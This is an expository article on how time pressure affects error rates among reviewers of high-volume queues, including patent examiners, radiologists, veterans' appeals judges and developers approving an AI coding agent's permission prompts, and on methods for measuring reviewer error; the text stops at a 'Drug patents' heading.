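# Time pressure and decision quality among people who review high-volume queues

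## Review queues and the two ways a reviewer can be wrong

A review queue is a stream of items that a person must judge, usually by approving or rejecting each one. The items may be patent applications, medical scans, reported posts, insurance claims or requests from software. Reviewers rarely choose their own pace, because an employer sets a target or the items arrive faster than anyone can read them carefully. Economists, psychologists, doctors and government auditors have studied how haste affects reviewers' decisions, mostly within their own fields, though the work is structured similarly across queues.

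Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office search older patents and technical literature to decide whether an invention is new enough for a patent, which is one of several tests it must pass. The office had 8,944 examiners at the end of fiscal year 2024 and received about 527,000 new applications that year, according to *Intellectual Property* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. For each application, the office sets a time budget, which is the time a reviewer has for one item. One examiner may get 16.6 hours for an application on fishing lures and 27.7 hours for one on satellite communication, while a junior colleague may get 30.2 hours for the lures. The office also sets each examiner a quota, the number of items a reviewer must finish in a set period, so an examiner who spends extra time on one application has to make up the time elsewhere.

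A radiologist reads scans and writes a report on each. The time available for each scan depends largely on how many are waiting. British hospitals aim to report on scans within 28 days, but more than a million imaging studies missed that target in 2024/25, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. A content moderator at a social media company looks at posts that users or software have flagged and leaves each one up or takes it down. The posts are often short, but the decision can depend on things outside the post, such as who is speaking and whether it is a joke.

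Software developers have the newest of these queues. Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code on a user's behalf. Under manual approval, it requests permission before it edits files, runs tests or executes commands, according to Anthropic's *Security* documentation page. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that these prompts require a developer to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions every day, often in the middle of other work. It also announced that an automated check would take over most of these decisions by default.

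A reviewer in any of these jobs can approve an item they should have rejected, which is a false approval, or reject one they should have approved, which is a false rejection.

| Reviewer | Approving means | False approval | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiner | granting the patent | a patent on something already known | no patent for a real invention |
| Radiologist | reporting the scan as clear | a missed tumour | needless tests for a healthy patient |
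| Content moderator | leaving the post up | a post that breaks the rules stays | a permitted post disappears |
| Developer | letting the command run | a command deletes or leaks data | a harmless command stops |

### What the approval rate reveals

The approval rate, the share of decided items that the reviewer approves, is the easiest thing to count in a queue, but it is a poor guide to error. Suppose 1,000 items arrive and 50 of them are faulty. A careful reviewer catches 40 of the faulty items (80%) and wrongly rejects 19 of the 950 sound ones (2%). The reviewer approves the other 941 (94.1%), including 10 faulty items. If haste cuts the catch rate to 50% and nothing else changes, the approval rate rises only to 95.6%, but the number of faulty items approved rises from 10 to 25.

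The reason is that faults are rare. Write *p* for the share of items that are faulty, *H* for the share of faulty items the reviewer catches (the reviewer's sensitivity) and *F* for the share of sound items the reviewer rejects. Then

approval rate = 1 − *pH* − (1 − *p*)*F*.

A fall in sensitivity raises the approval rate by only *p* times as much, here 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5 percentage points. An equal change in the error rate on sound items would move the approval rate 19 times as much, because there are 19 times as many of them. If the hurried reviewer also rejected 15 more sound items by mistake, the approval rate would stay at 94.1%, even though both kinds of error had increased.

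Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading, but grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate is consistent with both explanations. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who caught every dangerous command and a user who caught none would differ in approval rate by a tenth of a percentage point. Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans the program presents. This comparison is stronger evidence for its interpretation, but users may reject a plan as a matter of taste, which they rarely do with a single command. To learn how many faults get through, someone has to establish the right answers by re-examining decided items or planting items whose answers are known.

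### Speed against accuracy

People who decide faster tend to decide less accurately. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the effect's first demonstration for choices to 1911. In that experiment, the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer, sorted their answers by response time, and found that accuracy varied with it in an orderly way.

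The leading explanation for why people make more errors under time pressure is based on a statistical procedure suited to inspecting goods. An inspector who must accept or refuse a batch can examine units one at a time and stop once the evidence for either verdict is strong enough. Each unit takes time, so the inspector wants to examine as few as an acceptable error rate allows. The mathematician Abraham Wald worked out how to do this, and psychologists later proposed that the mind does something similar within a single decision, gathering noisy evidence until the total reaches a stopping point. A person in a hurry sets the stopping point lower, so the noise has less chance to average out and more verdicts are wrong.

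According to a rival account, people in a hurry guess on some items and give the others their full attention. Heitz describes a test in which people compared the lengths of two rectangles. The results fitted the guessing account when the comparison was easy, but when it was hard, accuracy still varied with time after the experimenter had set aside the likely guesses. Guessing can therefore be at most part of the explanation. In a review queue, an average of one minute per item may mean that the reviewer spent a minute on each item, or two minutes on half of them and none on the rest.

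The speed-accuracy trade-off describes one person doing one task at different speeds. It does not apply to comparisons between people, since an expert can be both quicker and more accurate than a novice. More time does not always help either, because at some point the reviewer has seen all there is to see.

### Weaker discrimination or a higher threshold

Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, separates two reasons a reviewer's catch rate can fall. Each item looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Faulty items usually look more suspicious than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects an item when it looks suspicious enough to pass a certain level, called the decision threshold. The catch rate falls if faulty items become harder to tell from sound ones. It also falls if the reviewer raises this threshold, even if they can still tell the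 two apart as well as before.

The theory measures the distance between the two groups, in standard deviations, and calls it *d*′. Many papers name this distance "sensitivity", which in medicine means the catch rate. To keep them apart, "discrimination" will mean *d*′ here and "sensitivity" the catch rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work, gives the standard formulas:

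*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and *c* is the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two groups. A higher *c* means the reviewer needs more evidence of a fault. The careful reviewer in the example has a *d*′ of 2.9 and a *c* of 0.6. Under the formulas, this reviewer's catch rate could drop to 50% in several ways.

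| Change | *d*′ | *c* | Faults approved | Sound items rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (careful reviewer) | 2.9 | 0.6 | 10 | 19 | 94.1% |
| Threshold rises, discrimination holds | 2.9 | 1.4 | 25 | 2 | 97.3% |
| False rejections stay at 2% (the example above) | 2.1 | 1.0 | 25 | 19 | 95.6% |
| Discrimination falls, *c* holds | 1.2 | 0.6 | 25 | 107 | 86.8% |

The same 25 faults get through in each of the three changed cases, but the approval rate ranges from 86.8% to 97.3%. Weaker discrimination can raise or lower the approval rate, depending on where the threshold ends up. False rejections are a better clue to what changed. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that false rejections become more common when discrimination weakens and less common when the threshold rises. This clue fails where reviewers already rarely reject sound items, because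 a rate near zero has little room to fall.

A high threshold for rejecting items can be right, because the best threshold depends on how common faults are and what each kind of mistake costs. If we count only the costs of mistakes, the formula for the threshold in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* reduces to the ratio of sound to faulty items, multiplied by the cost of a false rejection divided by the cost of a false approval. With 950 sound items, 50 faulty ones and equal costs, a reviewer should reject an item only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one. If a false approval instead costs 19 times as much as a false rejection, evidence that points even slightly towards a fault is enough to reject the item.

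Experiments suggest that time pressure mainly weakens discrimination. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, asked 760 people to judge whether news headlines were true. A six-second limit cut accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6%. People became worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but their threshold for calling a headline true did not measurably change. The limit was mild, since people in a pilot study with no limit typically took 6.9 seconds. Half the headlines were false, which is a far higher share of faults than most queues contain.

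*Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2017) reports a closer imitation of a queue, in which 80 students played passport officer. Each student compared 200 pairs of photographs, of which 15 showed two different people, while a row of icons showed how many travellers were still waiting. The average time allowed per pair either fell from ten seconds to two or rose from two to ten. Discrimination was worse at four and two seconds than at ten, but the threshold did not change reliably with the time allowed. In a second experiment, with 60 students, both discrimination and the threshold changed between six seconds and four. The effects were small, at 7 and 5 percentage points of extra error. The students used only about three seconds on average when they had eight, so the longer time limits hardly constrained them.

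Time on the task affected the students' verdicts more than time pressure did. Between the first and last fifth of the first experiment, the share of impostors they caught fell from 74% to 53%, while the share of genuine travellers they accepted rose from 66% to 81%. Discrimination did not reliably change, so the students' threshold had shifted. Because most pairs were genuine, the share of correct verdicts rose from about 67% to 79% even as the students let more impostors through. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly criticises studies of people who work with AI advice for reporting accuracy and agreement, neither of which shows whether the system's design has moved the threshold. Fysh and Bindemann could not say what caused the drift. Their students had been told that impostors would be the minority, and may have come to expect few of them.

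The participants in these experiments were students and paid volunteers making decisions that took seconds. The experiments are good evidence that discrimination and threshold can change separately, but weak evidence of how much either changes in an office where an item takes three minutes or sixteen hours.

### Load

The pressure to hurry usually starts with the queue as a whole. Load is the amount of review work that arrives in a period divided by the amount the reviewers can do in that period. Suppose an AI agent, or a team of them, sends 500 requests a day and each takes three minutes to review properly, for a total of 25 hours of review. One person working eight hours clears 160 requests, so the load is about 3.1 and the backlog grows by 340 a day. After a five-day week, 1,700 requests are waiting, which would take that person more than ten working days to clear even if no more arrived.

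In real queues, load tends to rise past 1 more slowly. The Royal College of Radiologists reports that over the past five years the number of complex scans in Britain has grown by 5.9% a year and the radiology workforce by 3.9%. If each radiologist kept to the same pace, load would have risen by about 2% a year, or 10% over the five years. Heads of department estimate that their own staff, working contracted hours, now report only 62% of CT scans. Overtime and outside companies cover the rest. Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Focuses on Backlog as GAO Flags Quality Issues* (2025) reports that the US patent office's backlog had passed 830,000 applications by May 2025 and was still growing. That is more than a year and a half of new applications.

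Someone who faces 500 requests a day with time for 160 has five possible responses:

- Work faster. To keep up, the reviewer would have to cut three minutes per request to about 58 seconds. A long queue may bring on some of this without any instruction.
- Choose among the items. The reviewer gives 160 requests the full three minutes and decides which ones those will be. The other 340 still wait, so the load stays where it was.
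- Let the queue grow. If the reviewer takes requests in order, one that arrives at the end of the first week waits more than two working weeks for a verdict.
- Add reviewers. Three people clear 480 requests a day, so it takes a fourth to stop the backlog growing.
- Stop reviewing some items. A rule or an automated check would have to settle 340 of the 500 requests, about two-thirds, before they reached a person.

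## How reviewer error is measured

Each of these responses changes how many wrong decisions reviewers make. Estimating that number requires comparing their decisions with more reliable answers, and there are seven common ways to get those answers.

| Source of the better answer | Who picks the items | Errors it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit sample | chance | both kinds |
| Supervisor's review | the supervisor, or even the reviewer | both kinds, among the items picked |
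| Appeal | whoever lost and has the right to appeal | the kind that harms that person |
| Second reviewer | usually chance | disagreements, which may or may not be errors |
| Better-resourced second body | people who apply to both bodies | both kinds |
| Later outcome | events, or people with a reason to sue | mostly false approvals |
| Seeded items | whoever plants them | the kinds someone thought to plant |

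### Random audit samples

An audit sample is a set of decided items that someone examines again to estimate the error rate. If chance alone picks the items, the sample's error rate will probably be close to that of the whole queue. To estimate an error rate *e* to within a margin *m* at 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *e*(1 − *e*) / *m*²

items. For an error rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, that is 3.84 × 0.0196 / 0.0001, or about 750 items. The size of the queue hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample. At three minutes an item, the audit would take 37.5 hours, which is nearly a full week for the person in the earlier example, who already has three times as many requests as time.

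Smaller audits can easily miss a serious change. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, an audit of 100 approved items would find about one fault from the careful reviewer and two or three from the hurried one, a difference that could be due to chance. A random sample may also include too few rejections, since the careful reviewer rejected only 59 items and a sample of 100 from the whole queue would include about six of them. An auditor can instead sample approvals and rejections separately, then weight each result by that group's share of the queue. This is a form of stratified sampling, which *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) describes as a way for US agencies to concentrate on the issues they suspect of causing errors.

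Auditors make mistakes too, and when faults are rare, an auditor's mistakes can outnumber the reviewer's. Suppose a second reviewer, as careful as the first, re-examines all 941 items that the first approved. Ten are faulty, and the second reviewer catches eight of them if the two people's mistakes are independent. The second reviewer also wrongly rejects 2% of the 931 sound items, or about 19. The audit therefore reports about 27 faults when there are 10, and most of the 27 are false alarms. To be more accurate, an auditor needs more time per item than the original reviewer had, or someone needs to check every reported fault again.

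Each year, quality assurance staff at the US patent office re-examine a random sample of about 12,000 office actions, the written decisions that examiners send to applicants. That is about 1% of the total, according to GAO, and enough to estimate an overall error rate to within one percentage point. In fiscal year 2023, 98% of the sampled actions complied with the rules on what kinds of thing a patent can cover, 96% with the rules on novelty, 94% with those on disclosure and 92% with those on obviousness. Only 84% complied with all four, so the error rate was 2 to 8% for individual requirements but 16% for whole decisions. The office publishes goals for each requirement but none for the combined figure, even though a patent that fails one requirement is defective.

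GAO found that managers changed the outcome of 41 of these audits between fiscal year 2021 and May 2024, 39 of them from a failure to a pass. The office's policy lets managers withdraw a fault after the examiner's department has seen the audit, but generally not add one. More than 80% of audits find no fault, and managers seldom look at those again, so any faults the auditors missed stay out of the figures. Rechecking the failures first makes some sense, since false alarms are common when faults are rare. Out of roughly 44,000 audits, the 39 changes raised the pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

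### Reviews by supervisors

The patent office uses different evidence to rate individual examiners. Supervisors review at least two of each examiner's actions a quarter and need not choose them at random. One examiner told GAO that their supervisor let them pick the work to submit, so they made sure to do those actions well. A supervisor who finds a clear error can also leave it out of the examiner's score and coach the examiner instead. Officials with experience of these reviews said they usually do this the first time or two. Several errors in one action count as one error.

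The scoring formula makes errors look even rarer. The office divides the number of reviews that found a clear error by all the actions the examiner issued that year, which treats every unreviewed action as correct. An average examiner issues about 140 actions a year. If all eight required reviews found a clear error, that examiner would score 8/140, or 5.7%, whereas dividing by the number of reviews would give 100%. The limit for a "fully successful" rating is 6.49%, so the examiner would pass. Nine errors in nine reviews would also pass, at 6.4%. The examiner would need ten errors to exceed the limit, and fewer than a fifth of examiners had ten or more reviews in any year from 2021 to 2023.

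Eight reviews would be too few to measure one examiner reliably, even with random selection and a better formula. If an examiner makes a mistake in 16% of actions, the rate in the office's own random audits, the chance of finding no mistakes in eight randomly chosen actions is 0.84⁸, or about one in four. Eight reviews may be enough to show an examiner what to do differently, which is how one official described their purpose. They cannot support fine distinctions between examiners, yet the office uses them to award quality ratings. In fiscal year 2023, more than four-fifths of examiners received one of the top two ratings.

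### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

Random selection does not guarantee an accurate score either. The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides US veterans' disputes over benefits, mostly for disability. A veteran who loses there can appeal to a separate court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, so researchers can compare the Board's own assessment of its decisions with the court's.

For nearly 15 years, a team of attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals reviewed a random 5 to 10% of draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues) used this as a natural experiment. Because the drafts were chosen at random, reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other respect, and any benefit of the review should have appeared in the court's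 decisions. The paper found none in more than 500,000 cases. Its companion, *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019), likewise found no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed the Board.

Throughout this time, the Board reported that 91 to 95% of its decisions were accurate. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers for Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), compares this figure with the court's record. In the same set of decisions, the Board's team found defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did. When veterans appealed decisions that the team had passed as error-free, the court reversed or sent back three-quarters of them.

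*VA Disability Benefits*, a GAO director's testimony to Congress (Curda, 2023), reports that the Board's attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts from its newer appeals process in fiscal year 2022, which gave an accuracy rate of 91.9%. Yet over three fiscal years, the court sent back about 80% of the decisions it received on appeal, often because the Board had not adequately explained its findings. Much of this gap comes from what the Board counts as an error. Its attorneys look only for errors they consider "undebatable", and most of the team must agree before one counts. A larger sample would not have closed the gap, because the Board's yearly margin of error was already only about 1.5 points. The definition of an error also affected earlier scores. The Board once counted mistakes in a decision's format, and GAO (2002) calculated that leaving them out would have raised its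 accuracy for fiscal year 2001 to 92%.

The Board also had a reason to prefer a lenient definition, since every error its attorneys found lowered a figure it reported to Congress. Ho and colleagues conclude from the Board's internal records that the review was probably ineffective by design, because correcting errors conflicted with getting a good accuracy score. David Ames, one of the researchers and a former head of the review office, calls its accuracy rate "an essentially arbitrary number" in Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). Patent office departments face a similar conflict, because a department that reported a fault the auditors had missed would lower its own quality figures. The Board now calls its measure a "quality assurance rate", according to the follow-up notes to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023).

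### Appeals and reversal rates

The court's figures do not give the Board's true error rate either. A reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that a higher body overturns or sends back, and people are more likely to appeal when they expect to win. Suppose a board refuses 1,000 claims and 100 of the refusals are wrong, an error rate of 10%. If 40 of the wrongly refused claimants and 10 of the rightly refused ones appeal, a court that makes no mistakes will reverse 80% of the appealed decisions. It would also reverse 80% if 500 of the refusals were wrong, an error rate of 50%, and the same numbers from each group appealed.

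A reversal may also leave the outcome unchanged. The veterans' court often sends a case back for more evidence or a better explanation, after which the Board can reach the same result. Ridgway and Ames (2018), in *Misunderstanding Chenery*, argue that the court sends back the vast majority of its cases and that most of this effort is wasted. If so, an 80% reversal rate reflects problems with the Board's written reasons more than the number of veterans who received the wrong result. The comparison of the Board's team with the court is better evidence that the internal review was lenient, because both assessed the same decisions, but it cannot establish how many outcomes were wrong.

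Appeals also reveal only the errors that someone has a reason and a right to challenge. According to the legal website Veterans Disability Info, only a person harmed by a Board decision can take it to the court, and the veterans' department cannot appeal. A veteran who wrongly receives a benefit has no reason to appeal, so false approvals do not reach the court. If a judge's employer counted only reversals, the judge could improve their record by approving doubtful claims.

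Lack of money or a lawyer may keep people with a good case from appealing. Ho, Marcus and Ray note that detention affects whether an immigrant appeals, however flawed the judge's order. They also note that errors in the veterans' study were about as common among unappealed decisions as among all decisions. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence of good work. Appeals are more useful for finding judges or legal issues with an unusual share of reversals, which an agency can then examine more closely.

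### Agreement between reviewers

When nobody knows the right answer, an organisation can give the same items to two reviewers and see how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading where approval is common, because two people who approve nearly everything will agree on most items without reading them. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

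Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each approves. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Two reviewers as careful as the one in the first example, whose mistakes are independent, would each approve 94.1% of items and agree on 94.7%. If each approved the same share at random, they would agree on 0.941² + 0.059², or 88.9%. Kappa is therefore (0.947 − 0.889) / (1 − 0.889), or about 0.52, which is much less impressive than 94.7%. Kappa also depends on how common faults are. If half the items were faulty, the same reviewers would agree on only 82% of items, but their kappa would rise to 0.63. Kappa may therefore differ between two queues even when their reviewers are equally careful.

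Agreement also doesn't prove that either reviewer is right. Two people in a hurry may skip the same check and miss the same faults. The same problem arises when one radiologist scores another's reports. Large disagreements are more informative. Ho, Marcus and Ray cite two disability judges in one office who served the same population of claimants but granted 89% and 19% of claims. If each claim had one right answer and the judges received similar cases, their error rates would add up to at least 70%. One cannot tell from the figures alone which judge made more of the errors.

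Some claims may not have one right answer, and the law gives judges discretion over how to weigh the facts. The Board of Veterans' Appeals cited its judges' independence when it rejected GAO's recommendation to study how consistent they are. Independence is a weak reason to reject such a study, though it is a good reason not to force judges to agree.

### A second office and later outcomes

Many inventors apply for a patent in both the United States and Europe, so two offices often judge the same invention. *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2024) uses the European Patent Office's decisions to check American ones. The European office applies similar standards and spends considerably more on each application. Frakes and Wasserman flag a possible false approval when the European office refuses an invention that the US office approved, and a possible false rejection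 when it grants a patent that the US office refused. Few other measures can show both kinds of error across so many decisions.

The flags are less reliable as a count of errors, because the European office also makes mistakes and the two bodies of law differ. If the US office were wrong on 10% of applications and the European office on 5%, independently, they would disagree on 14%. The benchmark works better for comparisons, such as whether US accuracy changed after a reform, provided European decisions did not change for other reasons at the same time. It also covers only inventions that someone thought worth protecting on both continents, and these may differ from the rest.

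Later events can also show whether a reviewer's decision was right. A tumour may become obvious a year after a radiologist reported a clear scan, or a court may invalidate a patent that an examiner granted. Such outcomes mostly expose false approvals, because people rarely find out what would have happened if a rejected item had been approved. For example, a developer who blocks a harmless command may never learn that it was harmless.

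Outcome data for patents come from a small and unusual group. Challengers contest fewer than 1% of patents before the patent office's own trial board. GAO reports that about a third of the patents in board proceedings that ended in fiscal year 2023 lost some or all of their protection. One study found that courts invalidate about 40% of the patents challenged before them. The patent office points out that companies accused of infringement often pay to license a strong patent and fight a weak one, so weak patents may reach court more often.

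Challengers also know more than the examiner did. The office studied the patents its trial board overturned and found that in most cases the examiner had never seen the earlier document that defeated the patent. A company facing a lawsuit can pay lawyers to search for many more hours than an examiner has. A longer search might have prevented the miss, so anyone deciding how much time examiners should have needs to count it, even though it may be unfair to blame the examiner.

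### Seeded items

Testers can measure reviewer error by adding seeded items, whose right answers they already know, to the queue. For example, airport security software projects pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of real luggage, and researchers have planted harmful commands among an AI agent's requests. Because testers know how many faulty items they planted, the share that reviewers catch is a direct estimate of the reviewers' sensitivity. Testers can also plant acceptable items to measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them.

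A reviewer who catches all 50 faulty items planted by a tester could still plausibly miss up to about 6% of faults. Someone who misses a share *m* of faults would catch all 50 with probability (1 − *m*)⁵⁰, which is 5% when *m* is 5.8%. To lower that limit to 1%, the reviewer would have to catch all of about 300 planted items.

An estimate based on planted faults applies only to faults like them. Testers tend to plant faults they can describe, while real ones may be subtler or of a kind nobody expected. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted ones. Seeding can change how reviewers behave, too. Adding 50 faulty items to a queue of 1,000 that already has 50 doubles the number of faults a reviewer meets, and people who meet faults more often may look harder for them or reject items on weaker evidence. Testers also have to make sure an approved planted fault does no damage, for example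 by stopping a planted command before it runs.

An organisation can use a few seeded items to estimate how many real faults a reviewer missed, without re-examining hundreds of approvals. Suppose the careful reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted items, or 80%. The reviewer also rejects 59 real items, and an auditor re-examines only those and finds that 40 were faulty. If real faults are as hard to spot as planted ones, those 40 are about 80% of the total, so the queue held about 50 real faults and the reviewer approved about 10 of them. The estimate is rough because only 50 items were planted, and anything from about 4 to 20 missed faults would fit the result.

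## Patent examiners: less time per application, more patents granted

Each time the US patent office promotes an examiner, it gives them less time per application. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to test whether having less time changes what reviewers approve. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the extra patents were weaker than average. These examiners were professionals who spent days on decisions that had legal force, unlike the volunteers in the experiments on headlines and passport photographs.

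### How the office sets the hours

The office starts with a base time for each technology and divides it by a factor for the examiner's grade on the General Schedule (GS), the pay scale for US federal employees:

hours per application = base time / grade factor

The USPTO divides the base time for an application by a factor that rises with the examiner's grade. *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (USPTO, 2025) gives factors of 0.7 for GS-7, 1.0 for GS-12 and 1.35 for GS-14. In the schedule that Frakes and Wasserman studied, an application on artificial intelligence has a base time of 31.6 hours, so a GS-7 examiner gets 45.1 hours and a GS-14 examiner gets 23.4. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, they get 19.7 and 10.2 hours. In that time, the examiner has to read the application, search earlier documents, write decisions and answer the applicant's arguments.

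The office measures an examiner's output by dividing the hours budgeted for the work they finished by the hours they spent examining. An examiner who finishes 72.7 budgeted hours of work in 69 hours scores 105%. Examiners spend about 77% of their paid time on applications, or 62 hours in two weeks. To score 100%, a GS-7 examiner of AI applications has to finish about 1.4 applications every two weeks, and a GS-14 examiner about 2.6.

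Experienced examiners should need less time, so giving them fewer hours per application is reasonable. The formula assumes that an examiner works 1.9 times as fast at GS-14 as at GS-7. If examiners' speed increases by less than that, promotion leaves them short of time.

### Why a shortage of time favours approval

US law presumes that an application meets the requirements for a patent, and the patent office has to show otherwise. An examiner who cannot state a ground for rejection must grant the patent, even if a longer search might have found one.

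Some grounds for rejecting a patent application take longer to establish than others. To reject an invention as not new, the examiner needs one earlier document that covers all of it. To reject it as obvious, the examiner usually has to find several documents that each cover a part, then explain why a person skilled in the field would have combined them. Granting a patent requires almost no written justification. Frakes and Wasserman therefore predicted that examiners with too little time would err mostly by granting patents they should have rejected.

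A hurried examiner could also write a vague rejection. Frakes and Wasserman thought this was unlikely to change many final outcomes, because even a weak rejection takes longer to write than a grant, and the applicant's reply creates more work later. Their research on deadlines did find hasty rejections in early rounds of review, but these postpone the final decision.

The approval rate is also more informative here than in a queue where faults are rare. Only 68% of the applications in the study became patents. If a third of applications are faulty, a 10-point fall in the examiner's sensitivity raises the approval rate by 3.3 points. In the earlier example, where 5% of items were faulty, the same fall raises it by 0.5 points.

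### The same examiners with less time

Frakes and Wasserman collected 1.4 million applications that were filed from March 2001 onwards and had a final outcome by July 2012. They matched these to staff records for about 9,000 examiners. A simple comparison of senior and junior examiners would have mixed the effect of time with every other difference between the two groups. They instead compared each examiner with the same person at other grades, using a statistical model that in outline was

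chance of a grant = examiner's usual rate + effect of the year + effect of grade + effect of experience.

They ran the model with and without the experience term. Grant rates rose at every promotion in both versions.

| Grade | Hours for an AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Rise with experience held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
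| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign first decisions | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

These figures come from a late manuscript, which gives the overall rise in the grant rate as 10 to 19 percentage points, compared with 9 to 19 in Frakes and Wasserman's 2014 working paper. In written answers to the US Senate, *Senator Tillis Questions for Professor Wasserman*, Wasserman cites the published article as finding a grant rate 13 to 29% higher at GS-14 than at GS-7. That is about 9 to 20 points at the average grant rate of 68%, so the versions agree closely. She also reports a rise of about 19 points with five more years of data.

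On average, obviousness made up 45% of the types of rejection an application received, and this share fell by 5 points between GS-7 and GS-14. Examiners also seem to have searched less. On average, they supplied 55% of the earlier documents listed on a patent, and applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share fell by 5 points, or by 2 points with experience held constant. This is a crude measure of searching, partly because it covers only applications that became patents.

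More grants could mean fewer false rejections, so Frakes and Wasserman used foreign decisions as a benchmark. They looked at about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan. Both foreign offices allowed 44% of these inventions. The share was 7 percentage points lower for patents that examiners had granted at GS-14 than for those they had granted at GS-7.

A 7-point fall in the average implies that the extra patents were much weaker than the rest. Suppose an examiner grants 55 of 100 applications at GS-7, and both foreign offices allow half of those 55 inventions, or about 27. At GS-14 the same examiner grants 65, and both foreign offices allow 43% of them, or about 28. Only about one of the ten extra patents would then be for an invention that both foreign offices allowed. These round numbers are based on two different sets of applications, so they indicate only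 the rough size of the gap.

The 2014 version of the study used other measures of quality. Owners were 21 percentage points less likely to pay to renew a patent after four years if the examiner had granted it at GS-14. Renewal reflects commercial value more than validity, since an owner may abandon a valid patent that earns nothing. A scholar who commented on the study at a conference praised it in Written Description's *Frakes & Wasserman on Time-Crunched Patent Examiners* (2014) but left open whether renewals and citations can identify good patents. The comparison with foreign offices is better evidence of false approvals, though it also cannot show that any particular patent is invalid.

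### Could something other than time explain the rise?

Promotions usually come with experience, and experienced examiners might grant more patents for reasons unrelated to how much time they have. They may have learned to recognise a sound application or become careless. The model can separate the effect of promotion from that of experience because examiners reach each grade after different numbers of years. An examiner's experience always equals the current year minus the year they started, so estimating separate effects for all three requires a further assumption. Frakes and Wasserman grouped experience into two-year blocks, which assumes that examiners within a block behave alike.

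With grade held constant, grant rates rose by 7 to 8 percentage points over an examiner's first few years, then returned to their starting level after about 14 years. Early experience therefore explains part of the simple estimate of an 18.6-point rise, so including experience in the model lowers that estimate to 10.3 points.

Examiners' grant rates jumped at a promotion and eventually fell while they stayed at the new grade. After the promotion to GS-14, the rate was 8 points above its level in the examiner's first years at GS-12, but from the ninth year at GS-14 it was more than 5 points below that peak. If experience alone made examiners more lenient, the rate should have kept rising. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to build rejections within the time they have, until the next promotion cuts that time again.

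Selective retention is a second possible explanation. If strict examiners tend to resign, the senior grades will have a larger share of lenient ones even if nobody changes. Comparing each examiner's grant rates over time removes most of this problem. Among examiners who rose from GS-7 to GS-14 during the study, the grant rate increased by 10.4 percentage points, but the sample had fewer than 49,000 applications, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 16 points. There is also evidence against the idea that the office promotes examiners just as they start to grant more. Grant rates were not climbing steadily before promotions, and the examiners who rose fastest had lower grant rates than their colleagues.

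Fast promotion limits the study in another way, as Written Description points out. Only 16% of GS-7 examiners stay at that grade for more than a year, so estimates that separate grade from experience in the junior grades depend on the unusual examiners who stay longer. The evidence is stronger from GS-12 upwards, where examiners commonly stay at a grade for several years.

Signing authority is the most serious rival explanation. A senior colleague has to approve a junior examiner's decisions. The second-to-last promotion in the table lets examiners sign initial decisions alone, and the last lets them sign all decisions alone, so they lose supervision as well as time. But 14.8 of the 18.6 points came before either promotion, as did 6.6 of the 10.3 points with experience held constant. Supervisors may still have checked less carefully as examiners rose through the lower grades. Frakes and Wasserman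 reply that a shortage of time would reduce obviousness rejections most, while laziness would not clearly do so. Supervisors would also have had to relax their checks at each promotion and then slowly tighten them again to produce the falls in the grant rate within grades.

Finally, senior examiners do not seem to receive better applications. Supervisors generally assign applications within a team at random or to whoever has room for more. As examiners were promoted, the share of their applications with an earlier filing in Europe or Japan did not change meaningfully, and neither did the share from large companies from GS-11 onwards. Together, these tests make less time per application the most likely cause of a substantial part of the rise, but promotions changed too many things at once to measure exactly how much of it was due to time.

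### Drug patents

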